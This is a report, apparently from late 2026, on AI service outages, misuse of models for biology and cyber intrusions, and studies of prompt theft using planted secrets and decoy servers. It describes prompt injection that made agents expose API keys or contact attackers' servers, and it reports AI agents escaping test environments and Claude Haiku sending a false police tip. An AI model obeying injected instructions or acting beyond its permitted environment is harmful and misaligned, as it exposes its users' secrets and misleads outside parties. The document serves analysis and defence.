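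The evidence is stronger for DeepSeek, because outside firms also observed the attack. On 27 January 2025, as its chatbot was becoming famous, DeepSeek announced "large-scale malicious attacks" and restricted new registrations. The disruption lasted several days. TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks* (2025) reports that the security company NSFOCUS detected three waves of traffic against DeepSeek's network address, one on each of the three days up to the announcement. NSFOCUS's *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* (2025) reports that DeepSeek moved to a new address and the attackers soon launched another round against its website, chat service and the interface that other programs use.

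XLab, a Chinese security laboratory, found that two established botnets, HailBot and RapperBot, later joined the attack on DeepSeek. In Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times*, an XLab expert took this as a sign of professional attackers. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in portraying DeepSeek as a victim. The technical findings don't identify who paid for the attack, or show how much of the disruption came from attack traffic and how much from the millions of new users who arrived in the same week.

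*AI firms under fire as DDoS attacks surge amid global scrutiny* (Solano, 2025) reports that Cloudflare saw a 347% jump in DDoS attacks on AI services in September 2025. That figure counts attempts, and an attack that Cloudflare blocks may not cause an outage.

There are very few case reports for 2026. ThreatCluster's *OpenAI Cyberattack* (2026) relays a claim by Cyber Av3ngers, a group tied to Iran, that it disrupted OpenAI's services on 22 May, but OpenAI does not seem to have confirmed it. MazeBolt's *What DDoS Attacks Were Reported in May 2026?* (2026) lists no AI services, although MazeBolt sells DDoS testing and its list includes several unverified claims.

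Companies may be hiding attacks. In *If it looks like a DDoS attack*, Matthew Andriani of MazeBolt (2026) argues that official explanations deserve more suspicion. The article discusses a run of outages at US banks, airlines and email services in November 2026, which Walker (2026) considered probably unconnected in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*. Andriani has a product to sell, but the ChatGPT case shows that a company's first explanation can be wrong. On the other hand, a company that has broken its own service might prefer to blame an attacker, and in 2026 OpenAI repeatedly published detailed accounts of failures caused by OpenAI itself or by a supplier.

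### Failures without an attacker

On 23 July 2026, ChatGPT, the programming agent Codex and OpenAI's service for developers had problems for nearly seven hours. OpenAI (2026) traced them to routine network maintenance at an infrastructure provider. The provider's maintenance system mistakenly extended the work to additional devices and removed the routes that carried traffic in and out of a region. OpenAI's engineers began moving traffic elsewhere, and the provider reversed the change. As service was recovering, the provider's automatic DDoS protections switched on in more regions and dropped legitimate traffic, and OpenAI had to ask the provider to lift them.

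OpenAI does not explain what triggered the protections, but a rush of reconnecting users can look much like an attack. The public record for 2026 therefore has clearer evidence of an outage caused by a defence against flooding than of one caused by flooding itself.

Automatic retries can also overload a service. When a request fails, software often sends it again. If every failed request leads to three more attempts, traffic can rise to four times its normal level just when the service has the least capacity to spare. Retries contributed, to varying degrees, to three other OpenAI outages. OpenAI reported that on 3 February 2026 a configuration change put the wrong type of data into a critical program, and retries then slowed the recovery. The next day, cloud maintenance briefly reduced the capacity of a database, and OpenAI found that unexpected retries from its own internal services had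 multiplied the load. In the third outage, apparently on 20 April, OpenAI found that retries had worsened an overload in the system that authorises users' requests.

Other companies disclose less. DeepSeek's chatbot was unavailable for about seven hours on the night of 29 to 30 March 2026, and the company gave no cause. DeepSeek had more than 355 million users at the time, according to *DeepSeek Outage Shakes AI Service Used by 355M Worldwide* (Jungco, 2026). The chatbot had not been down for more than two hours at a time since early 2025, although the interface for developers had. On 25 November 2026, some ChatGPT users had errors for 4 hours and 24 minutes, and *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (IsAIDownNow, 2026) lists no published cause. There is no evidence that an attack caused either outage, although it is possible.

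On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT failed within about an hour and a half of each other. Outages are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that it was unusual for all three to be down at once. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* says Grok failed first, although it lists Claude's first errors at 13:23 UTC and Grok's at 13:30. ChatGPT's problems began shortly before 15:00. Some users complained about Gemini as well, but Google acknowledged no fault.

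Anthropic cited an "infrastructure issue". Nobody has shown that the outages had a common cause, and the large cloud companies had reported no major failures at the time. The timing may have been a coincidence, or the services may share a supplier that has no public status page. Users who switched from Claude and Grok to ChatGPT could also have added to its load, though that is speculation.

### Counting the outages

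Ookla runs Downdetector, a website where people report that a service isn't working. It counted 51 days of serious disruption across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot in the United States in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026). A day counts when a service receives more than ten times its median number of daily reports, and the same date can count once for each service.

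Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 days, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two. This probably overstates how much less reliable Claude became. When a service gains users quickly, a modest fault draws more complaints than a serious one did before, so it is more likely to pass a threshold based on the median. Claude's growth doesn't explain the whole increase, though, because the other three services had 12 such days between them, up from at most six a year earlier.

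Ookla's figure measures complaints, not hours of downtime. Using providers' own incident notices, the monitoring company IsDown (2026) counted 24 incidents at Anthropic in January 2026, lasting about 89 hours in total. That would be 12% of the month, but most of the incidents were minor, and many involved only higher error rates in particular models while the rest of the service still worked. DeepSeek and Google Gemini reported no incidents that month, which may reflect what they choose to publish as much as how reliable they were.

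Whether an outage counts as an AI incident also depends on who classifies it. The OECD's automated monitor classified an OpenAI outage in July as not harm under its definition (OECD, *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services*, 2026). Six weeks later, it classified the September failures as "a direct harm" to users (OECD, *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally*, 2026). A count based on such entries could rise or fall without any change in the services.

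### Dependence on a few providers

A company's writing assistant, customer chatbot and programming tool may come from three vendors but all stop at once because the vendors rent the same model. Intermediaries such as 302.ai add another dependency. The model providers depend on a few cloud companies and on firms that route and protect internet traffic.

Several failures at those deeper levels have affected AI users. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's cloud led to more than 315,000 reports of disruption in the United States, according to IEEE ComSoc, and a fault in Microsoft's cloud nine days later led to nearly 96,000. Solano reported that a configuration error at Cloudflare on 18 November took down both ChatGPT and the social network X. The error also affected Downdetector, one of the main tools for counting outages, for about 22 hours, according to IsDown's *Downdetector.com, API and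 Explorer* (2025).

Using a second model provider protects less against outages when both providers depend on the same supplier. Suppose a company uses two providers, and each is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both will be down together only 0.01% of the time, which is less than an hour a year. If half of each provider's downtime is caused by outages at a cloud company they both use, both will be down together for about 44 hours a year, so the second provider removes only half of the downtime instead of nearly all of it.

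Shared failures also affect many firms on the same day, which makes the losses harder to insure and is one reason regulators set resilience rules for banks. The harm to each firm grows as the firm gives models longer tasks. Someone who can't get an answer from a chatbot can wait or look elsewhere, but an agent that stops halfway through updating customer accounts may leave only some of them updated.

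A second provider is still worth having for work that can't wait, preferably one that runs on a different cloud. But it weakens confidentiality, because one more company receives the firm's prompts and documents.

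## Case reports of attempts at large-scale misuse

The public record of catastrophic misuse is much shorter than that of leaks and outages, and most of its detail comes from one company, Anthropic. Nobody has publicly traced a completed biological attack to a model's help. Criminals and spies have used models to run large parts of real break-ins and stolen a great deal of data that way, but none of these break-ins seems to have caused national-scale damage.

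### Five biology cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of its cases involve scientists who used Claude for research that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic knows of no other company that has published such evidence. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries, and it does not claim that any of them meant harm.

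| Research | What Claude did | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus more harmful | Edited later research documents | Blocked the original grant application |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Helped with planning, data analysis and editing for several weeks | Kept the work off all but the weakest models |
| How viruses of the smallpox family evade immunity | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
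| Venom toxins, mainly for new medicines | Helped build a catalogue and a program to optimise toxins | Let most of the work through |
| Redesign of several toxins for a national programme | Helped with the research and the progress reports | Let most of the work through |

News coverage gave the impression that Anthropic had stopped all of these attempts. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, used the word "blocked", as did several other outlets, which is accurate for the chikungunya application and partly accurate for the bird flu work. In the other three cases, Claude did most of what the scientists asked, and Anthropic closed the accounts afterwards. This was largely by design, because Anthropic's biological filter is meant to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these users were specialists working on other things.

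Anthropic showed the most concern about the chikungunya case. Mosquitoes spread the virus, which causes fever and severe pain that can last for months. In May 2026 a user asked Claude for help with an application to fund gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. The applicants seemed to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to an online platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where it does not offer Claude. It closed the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The platform then sent another company's model questions that Claude would refuse. Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic did not say whether that model answered. The research continued, so the refusal may only have moved some of the work elsewhere.

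The bird flu case involved a more dangerous virus but less capable help. Related strains kill roughly half of the people with confirmed infections, but they have not caused a pandemic so far because they spread poorly from person to person. The scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about early-stage research. Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical, because its filters had confined the user to two older, weaker models.

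How dangerous the smallpox-family application seems depends on who describes it. Gounder writes that the researcher wanted to alter the viruses to better evade immune defences. Anthropic describes a plan to find viral genes that disable a host defence, and to confirm that removing one of them weakens the virus in mice. Knowledge of these genes could serve either purpose, but the experiment Anthropic describes would make a virus less dangerous.

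Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It takes the five cases as a sign that scientists linked to hostile states routinely get around its access controls, often knowing that their work also has military uses. It does not take them as a sign that a biological attack aided by Claude is close.

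### Disagreement over intent

Some experts who saw the findings before publication drew stronger conclusions than Anthropic did. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, called the findings examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly headed the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also thought bad actors were involved. But Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told Volz that the company does not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon.

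Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody can tell from these cases whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. All the pathogens already circulate somewhere and threaten public health, and the US military also pays for research on infectious diseases. Hiding one's location from Anthropic may be a sign of a secret programme, or an ambitious scientist may do it because a foreign company won't sell them the best available tool. A second expert, who asked Gounder for anonymity, found the cases compatible with legitimate research.

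Koblentz's argument is stronger on the public evidence. To judge a laboratory's purpose, Koblentz would look at its publications, its funding and other signs that the country has an active weapons programme. Outsiders can't do that while the names are secret. Anthropic may have a good reason to protect scientists who could be innocent, but readers then have to rely on its judgement or that of the few people it briefed.

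Research that looks harmless can still warrant suspicion. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* argues that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary science. The company's threat report gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. A scientist could therefore contribute to a weapon while describing the project honestly to Claude. But this argument also applies to every innocent laboratory, so it can justify caution but can't show that any of the five cases was a weapons project.

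### Plots with a clear purpose

The purpose is much clearer in one alleged biological plot. Police in the Indian state of Gujarat stopped a 35-year-old doctor's car on 7 November 2025 and found pistols and materials that they linked to the poison ricin, according to ORF's *Foiled Ricin Terror Plot*. Police say the doctor was planning an attack for the Islamic State group. A lead investigator told The New York Times that the doctor had asked ChatGPT and Google's AI-assisted search for advice (*AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, 2026). OpenAI replied that, judging by public reports, the information was already available online.

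By September 2026 prosecutors had charged the doctor and two other men, but the courts were still weighing the evidence, as IBTimes UK's *Doctor Charged in ISIS-Linked 'Bio-Terror' Plot To Carry Out Mass Poisoning* (2026) reported. Ricin does not spread from person to person, so even a successful attack could not have started an epidemic. The case is evidence that people with violent aims, like many other people, consult chatbots, but it is not yet evidence that the chatbot made a difference.

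Many more people have asked similar questions without any known plot. Hundreds of users asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons in the year from summer 2025, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. Some received guides that OpenAI's own employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report any of the users to the authorities, though the law did not require it to. Nobody knows how many were curious, joking or testing the safeguards.

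Scientists who test the models have produced more alarming conversations. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist hired by an AI company to test a chatbot before its release, told The New York Times that the chatbot had described how to release a modified pathogen and had raised points he had not thought to ask about. These conversations demonstrated flaws in the models but were not incidents of misuse. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google said the chats the newspaper showed them lacked the detail needed to cause harm.

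The clearest case of intent in Anthropic's report involves conventional weapons. A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Volz says the context points to the Houthi militia. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the group's requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours asked Claude why. The group already had the hardware and the motive, and used Claude for skilled labour. People fear roughly the same combination in biology, although testing again after a failure is far easier and safer with a rocket than with a pathogen.

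### Break-ins run by models

Language models have clearly caused harm when used in cyberattacks. In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacker had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. The victims included health-care providers, emergency services and government bodies, and the ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, according to The Japan Times (2025).

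Three months later, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), about a campaign it had detected in mid-September and attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that Claude carried out 80–90% of the intrusion work, from studying the targets to preparing stolen data for removal. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins among roughly 30 targets.

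The 2026 cases in Anthropic's September report are larger, and the attackers are more varied.

| Campaign | Attacker | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, 2025 | One hacker | At least 17 organisations |
| Espionage, 2025 | Group backed by the Chinese state | About 30 targets, a handful of confirmed break-ins |
| Espionage, 2026 | Group linked to the Russian state | More than 20 targets, email stolen from at least eight |
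| Theft and extortion, 2026 | Suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters | Data from thousands of organisations through one software vendor |
| Espionage, 2026 | Chinese-speaking team, including two undergraduates | About 50 targets, at least three of them breached |
| Attacks on the AI industry, 2026 | Russian-speaking criminals | About 30 AI companies in four days |
| Political hacking, 2026 | One French speaker | 42 targets, at least 14 breached |

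People still chose the targets and decided what to do with the stolen data, but agents did most of the work in between, against several victims at once. Anthropic says that none of these operations depended on an entirely new technique, and that what changed was the cost of labour. The first claim is a little too reassuring. Anthropic also reports that the French speaker used Claude to exploit an undocumented flaw in WordPress, common website software, against at least four sites, and that the Chinese-speaking team found several unknown flaws in a major security product. Still, most of the break-ins began with stolen passwords, exposed systems or outdated software. Ordinary precautions against these would have helped whether or not the attacker was using a model.

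These cases connect misuse with data leaks. Anthropic records the ShinyHunters affiliates' intrusion into an airline's passenger systems as misuse of Claude, and for the airline it was also a breach of customer data. The airline's loss does not strictly count as enterprise harm, since it did not come from an AI system that the airline used or offered. But its security staff face the same work and the same customers afterwards as they would if it had.

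A leak of API keys at one company can give attackers the means to breach another. The affiliates stole keys for AI services from their victims and then used the models at the victims' expense. They used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The key's owner risks the surprise bills described earlier, and the attack also appears to come from the owner's account.

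The attacks on the AI industry are also among the few known cases of criminals using prompt injection. The attackers planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated test system, which then exposed the vendor's keys for several model providers. Anthropic learned of this because the attackers were using Claude. If they had run a model on their own computers, the case might never have become public, which supports the suspicion that such attacks are more common than news reports suggest. The attackers' stated aim was access to an unreleased Claude model. They failed, but criminals are evidently trying to reach the restricted models that could matter most for catastrophic misuse.

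None of these cases was a national catastrophe. The ShinyHunters affiliates seem to have stolen the most data, taking more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identifiers and millions of payment card records. They also seem to have come closest to causing physical damage, at an energy company where they claimed they could control the current in customers' home car chargers. The claim comes from the extortionists themselves, and there is no report that they tried it.

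Some events of 2026 fit neither concern because nobody intended an attack. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, and the European Commission plans to investigate both companies, Reuters reported in December. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) added cases on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In one, according to Fortune, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

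### What the absence of a catastrophe can prove

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the model in question. Ortutay notes that Anthropic published its September report while preparing to sell shares to the public, and two days after one of its researchers announced a resignation over safety. A threat report makes a company look vigilant and its product look powerful. Anthropic also uses the report to accuse several Chinese competitors of copying Claude, so it has a commercial reason to favour tighter controls on foreign users. But it also admits that three of the five biology projects went ahead largely unhindered, which is not flattering. Outsiders have confirmed parts of the cyber record, and Microsoft separately described a method that the Russian-linked group used, but nobody outside Anthropic seems to have confirmed the biology cases.

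The record also has large gaps. Axios points out that anyone can download an open model and run it on a private computer, where no provider sees the questions. A refusal leaves at most an entry in a company's logs, and someone who gives up after a failed experiment may leave no trace. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel ones. There could therefore have been far more attempts than are known, although many of the unknown ones may have been feeble.

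A completed mass attack would be much harder to miss. Its absence is therefore better evidence than the small number of reported attempts, but how much it proves depends on how rare such attacks would be anyway. If they happen independently at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *t* years is

*P(none) = e^(−rt)*

ChatGPT opened to the public four years ago, at the end of November 2022, so *t* is 4.

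| Average rate of mass attacks | Chance of four years without one |
|---|---|
| One a year | 2% |
| One in 5 years | 45% |
| One in 50 years | 92% |
| One in 500 years | 99% |

Four years without a large-scale attack nearly rule out a rate of one attack a year, but they hardly distinguish one in 50 years from one in 500. Someone who started with even odds between one in five years and one in 500 should now put about 31% on the more frequent rate, a modest drop from 50%. If only the last year counts, because earlier models were too weak to help, the figure falls only to 45%. Anthropic gives some support for counting only the last year, since it says that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, and that it can no longer say this of current ones.

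Sceptics can make a stronger argument from small attacks, which are common enough to count. The New York Times puts biological attacks since 1970 at a few dozen, most of them fairly small. Hiebert, in *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?*, notes that terrorists and lone attackers have often tried, with limited success. So people had the motive before chatbots existed. If lack of knowledge had been the main obstacle, wide access to models should have led to more successful attacks, at least small ones.

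A rough calculation somewhat supports this. Suppose "a few dozen" means 36 attacks in 56 years, or about 0.64 a year. If models had tripled that rate for the past four years, there should have been about five additional attacks, and the chance of seeing none would be under 1%. The public record contains no completed attack traced to a model. This is fairly good evidence against a large, immediate effect on crude attacks, provided investigators would have noticed and disclosed a model's role. The evidence is much weaker if models became useful only in the past year, when a tripled rate would have added about 1.3 attacks and the chance of seeing none would be 28%.

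One possible explanation for the four years without a serious attack is that making a virus is physically difficult. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared it to taking apart a Swiss watch and putting it back together. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that companies' tests of their models largely leave out such practical obstacles, and that trials with people doing physical work are probably needed to answer the sceptics. Palacios was more concerned about experienced people using AI, and the number of crude attacks is a poor guide to the risk from them. A skilled group might spend years preparing one serious attack, so four years without one could mean either that no such group exists or that one is still preparing.

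## Measurements on systems in use

Observing AI systems in use gives a better idea of how often companies lose data through them than case reports, which can't show frequency. Researchers who did this found employees routinely using personal AI accounts on company devices, and attackers stealing prompts from firms that host models. They found very little evidence about catastrophic misuse, which is so rare that these methods would probably miss it.

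*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the security company Dragos planted fake secrets in prompts to see who would use them. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* covers attacks on decoy servers. Verizon's 2026 annual report on data breaches includes logs of what employees upload and a study, made with Anthropic, of malicious Claude users. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Munera, 2026) summarises both.

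| Method | What the researchers watched | Period | What counts as a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted secrets | About two million prompts | July to November 2026 | Someone uses a secret from a prompt |
| Decoy servers | Imitation AI servers on the internet | 90 days | Someone attacks a server |
| Upload logs | Employees' uploads from company devices | Verizon's 2026 edition | Software flags an upload |
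| Banned accounts | 793 malicious Claude users | March 2025 to February 2026 | Anthropic acts against a user |

### How a planted secret exposes a reader

A *canary token* is a fake secret planted so that any use of it shows that someone has read it. Dragos mainly planted web addresses that nobody else knew and keys to accounts at AWS, Amazon's cloud service. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains that the keys were real but opened empty accounts that logged all activity.

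Suppose a researcher asks a model to check a short program that contains such a key. The key appears only in this prompt. The researcher records which model and hosting company the prompt is for, which intermediary will carry it, and whether it is marked for zero data retention. If someone tries to log in to Amazon with the key three days later, Amazon logs the time and internet address of the attempt. The researcher then looks up the key in these records to find which prompt somebody read, where it was going, and its privacy setting.

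A single use of a key doesn't show where the prompt leaked, because an intermediary, a reseller and a host may all have handled it. Comparing many keys can narrow this down. If keys sent to one host are used whichever intermediary carried them, while keys sent through the same intermediaries to other hosts are not, that host is the likely source.

Dragos also mapped the routes. It put image links in the prompts, so any system that loaded an image revealed its address. It also sent slightly faulty requests, which made each company along the route pass back the error message it had received from the next. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system it could not identify.

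Sending so many prompts also made it easier to catch thieves who use only a little of what they steal. If a thief tries each stolen key with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* planted keys gives the theft away is

*P = 1 − (1 − p)^n*

A thief who tries a random 1% of the stolen keys has a 1% chance of trying any given planted key. If 200 of the stolen keys are planted, the chance of trying at least one of them is 87%.

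### Thefts at three hosting companies

Constantin reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (2026) that Dragos caught attackers stealing prompts from three hosting companies, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The prompts were bait, but real attackers stole them, so these were incidents and not just demonstrated flaws. The companies were also processing real customers' prompts at the time, and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

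The largest theft took place during a few short periods in late October. Dragos had sent one host a couple of hundred AWS keys, each in a single request, and the attacker took every request from those periods. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that the attacker tested some keys within hours, searched the accounts for stored files and passwords, and tried to create new users to keep access. The attacker also tried to create keys for Amazon's AI models, which would have allowed LLMjacking at the account owner's expense.

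Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the host had rejected before any model processed them. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived at the host. KBY Technologies points out that this has not been confirmed. The inference is plausible, but an attacker with access to a log that included rejected requests might have left the same traces.

The earliest theft began in mid-July. One attacker seems to have broken into two of the three hosts, because someone used secrets from both together from one rented server. On 1 November this attacker started using ARTEX, an AI-driven security testing tool, but only to check that the stolen keys still worked.

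Dragos has not named the three hosts. OpenRouter, an intermediary that passes requests to many hosting companies, removed three hosts from its service after the study but has not named them or said whether they are the same three. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself, and links to security notices from Novita, Phala and Together AI.

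Together AI's notice closely matches one of the thefts. The company had stored samples of customers' prompts from June and July for testing. Its AI programming agent then published a password to these samples, and an outsider downloaded them, including five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted (Faisal, 2026, *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*). A language model did contribute to this leak, by making a mistake that human programmers also make.

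### Resellers and a laboratory that opened links

Other readers got the prompts without breaking in. On one online marketplace, sellers offered access to models at the lowest prices and logged what customers sent. Dragos traced some of them to what looked like home internet connections. One person in France manually tried to log in with passwords from two prompts, then tried several of the planted AWS keys from the same computer.

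One of those keys was never meant for the marketplace. An intermediary had quietly forwarded some of its traffic there, and has since told Dragos that it stopped. A customer can therefore use a reseller without choosing one. The concern extends beyond one American security company. Jiang reports in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (2026) that China's Ministry of State Security had warned developers in June 2026 about unofficial services that relay requests to foreign models.

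Dragos also found AI companies opening the planted links. The systems of one Chinese AI laboratory opened links from more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models between July and October. The share was about two-thirds for requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention. Links in prompts sent to an American company that resold the laboratory's models received the same visits.

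The laboratory that Dragos's original post left unnamed is very probably MiniMax. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Dragos had identified MiniMax as the company that exposed users' confidential data. MiniMax had already responded to OpenRouter's findings on 24 November. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), it explained that a security monitoring system had copied web addresses out of some requests, stored them in a log and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax says it has switched this off on the routes it has confirmed and found no sign that prompts or answers had otherwise reached outsiders.

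That explanation accounts for most of the visits, and it may also account for Dragos's strangest observation. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, someone posted the secret link it contained in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, three computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link. The Hacker News concludes that whoever posted it was reading a stored copy of the whole prompt, but a log of links would have been enough, and if the provider was MiniMax, it kept one. The provider's staff may simply have been investigating Dragos's complaint.

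It is harder to explain why a program on another cloud later tried to copy private code repositories mentioned in the prompts, and did so only for that laboratory's models. MiniMax has deleted the recorded addresses from its logs, which also makes its account harder for outsiders to check. Even by that account, MiniMax stored part of what some customers sent, despite a promise that it would store nothing.

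American companies opened links too. One large US provider was still visiting a secret link more than two months after Dragos sent a single request to its search service. A search service has good reason to open web pages, so the visits themselves are less suspicious, but the delay shows that the company kept the address.

### Why zero data retention failed

Zero data retention is a promise about what a provider stores, so it doesn't stop a thief from copying requests while the provider is processing them. If Dragos is right about the October theft, the attacker took the prompts before the privacy setting could take effect. Moore said that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside". In the other two thefts, some of the stolen requests had the setting enabled.

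Stronger technical protection can have a similar weakness. NEAR AI (2026), which sells confidential processing of prompts, reported that an intruder got into one of its servers in November through a flaw in the software that runs the models. The intruder could have seen users' requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode.

The promise also binds only the company that made it, but a prompt may pass through several companies, each of which can see the whole text. Customers can easily misread the settings too. On OpenRouter, turning off training excludes companies that train on customers' data, but not companies that only store it. To avoid storage, a customer must change a separate setting, which allows storage by default.

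After the study, OpenRouter withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's service for one model. It withdrew the status from some of them as a precaution, so the total is not a count of broken promises. But the withdrawals show that OpenRouter had been offering the status without being sure that the providers qualified for it.

Zero data retention still reduces the possible loss. The October attacker could take only what arrived during the theft if the host kept no copies, whereas the outsider who got into Together AI's samples could take prompts that were weeks old. A company that has to send confidential text to a model is safer with a promise of zero retention, and safer still if it keeps passwords out of its prompts and sends them through few intermediaries. Dragos considers a hosted model least exposed when the customer buys access directly from the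 company that runs it.

### What planted secrets miss

The count of three breached hosts is a minimum, because Dragos's method would not detect a spy who reads a prompt for a company's product plans and leaves the AWS key alone. Such a spy might do more damage than a criminal who tries the key for money. The method can also overstate a leak, since a program may open every link without anyone reading the prompt.

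The findings don't give a rate for the average company either. The couple of hundred keys stolen in October amount to roughly one for every 10,000 prompts in the whole study. But the risk may have been close to 100% for a customer who used that host during those periods, while a customer who never used it had no risk from that theft. An overall rate would depend mostly on how Dragos divided its prompts among hosts, which may not match how companies divide theirs.

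Dragos sells security, so it benefits from alarming results. But some of the companies confirmed important parts of its study against their own interest. Together AI admitted to losing prompts, and MiniMax admitted to opening links. These admissions make the study more convincing than most research by security vendors.

### Decoy servers

Many companies run AI software on their own servers and so avoid some of these intermediaries. Wiz found self-hosted AI software in 90% of the cloud environments it examined. It also set up decoys that imitated popular AI programs and recorded activity on them for 90 days to see who attacks such software. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a decoy, so almost any activity on it is worth investigating, whereas the same activity on a real company's server might go unnoticed among ordinary requests.

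Several of the decoys imitated LiteLLM, the tool through which intruders reached Mercor. LiteLLM passes a company's requests to different model providers and may hold the keys for all of them, so a single break-in can expose every AI account the company has. Wiz saw attackers get in through known flaws in the software. Some then searched the program's working memory for its master key, which was not stored in any file, so they had evidently studied how LiteLLM works. Others asked which models the server could reach, information that would help a thief decide whether the access was worth stealing.

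Attackers usually aimed to make money from the server's computing power by installing programs that mine cryptocurrency. One hid the program in a folder named like those that Claude Code creates. A company attacked this way loses computing capacity and money, but not necessarily data. However, more serious attackers use some of the same flaws. Wiz notes that other researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to one combination of them.

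Wiz also reports prompt injection against agents that could run commands on their servers. The attackers could not see the agent's answer, so they injected instructions to contact a computer they controlled. A connection to that computer showed them that the injection had worked. When attacks succeeded, the attackers again installed mining software.

This matters because public cases of criminals using prompt injection are scarce. The evidence is indirect, however. Wiz recorded the commands that ran but not the prompts, and the example prompt it published is a reconstruction. Prompt injection is a reasonable explanation, since other attackers have published instructions for doing the same thing, but an ordinary flaw that lets outsiders run commands could leave similar traces.

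Wiz doesn't say how many attacks there were in total, and a total would be hard to interpret. Decoys mostly attract people who scan the whole internet for easy targets, and reveal little about attackers who target a particular company. An experienced attacker may also recognise a decoy and leave. Decoys hold no real customer records, so they can't be used to estimate how much a victim would have lost.

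*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) describes a scan that found 36,769 AI services exposed to the internet. Only 2% of them, or about 735, had a basic login check in front. Some of the others may require a key at a later stage, so the scan doesn't prove that 98% were open to anyone. Together with Wiz's results, the scan suggests that an unprotected AI server is likely to attract attackers, most of whom will not care who owns it.

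### Uploads and shadow AI

Most of the exposure inside companies involves no attacker. According to Munera, the share of employees who regularly use AI on company devices rose from 15% to 45% in a year. Of these users, 67% used personal accounts, which is about 30% of all employees. In the average company, more than 15% of users had also installed unapproved AI browser extensions, which may be able to read the internal pages an employee visits even if the employee pastes nothing.

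Verizon also used records from data-loss prevention tools, which check what leaves a company's devices and flag anything that breaks a rule. Source code was the most common material that employees sent to outside AI services, well ahead of images and structured data such as tables. Research and technical documents sent to unapproved services appeared in 3.2% of rule violations. A few pages of such documents about an unreleased product could be worth more to a competitor than a large amount of routine code.

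Detections of shadow AI have quadrupled, and it is now the third most common non-malicious employee action that these tools flag. Much of that rise may reflect wider use of AI. If the share of regular users tripled while flagged actions quadrupled, the number per regular user rose by only about a third. This comparison is rough because the two figures may not cover the same companies.

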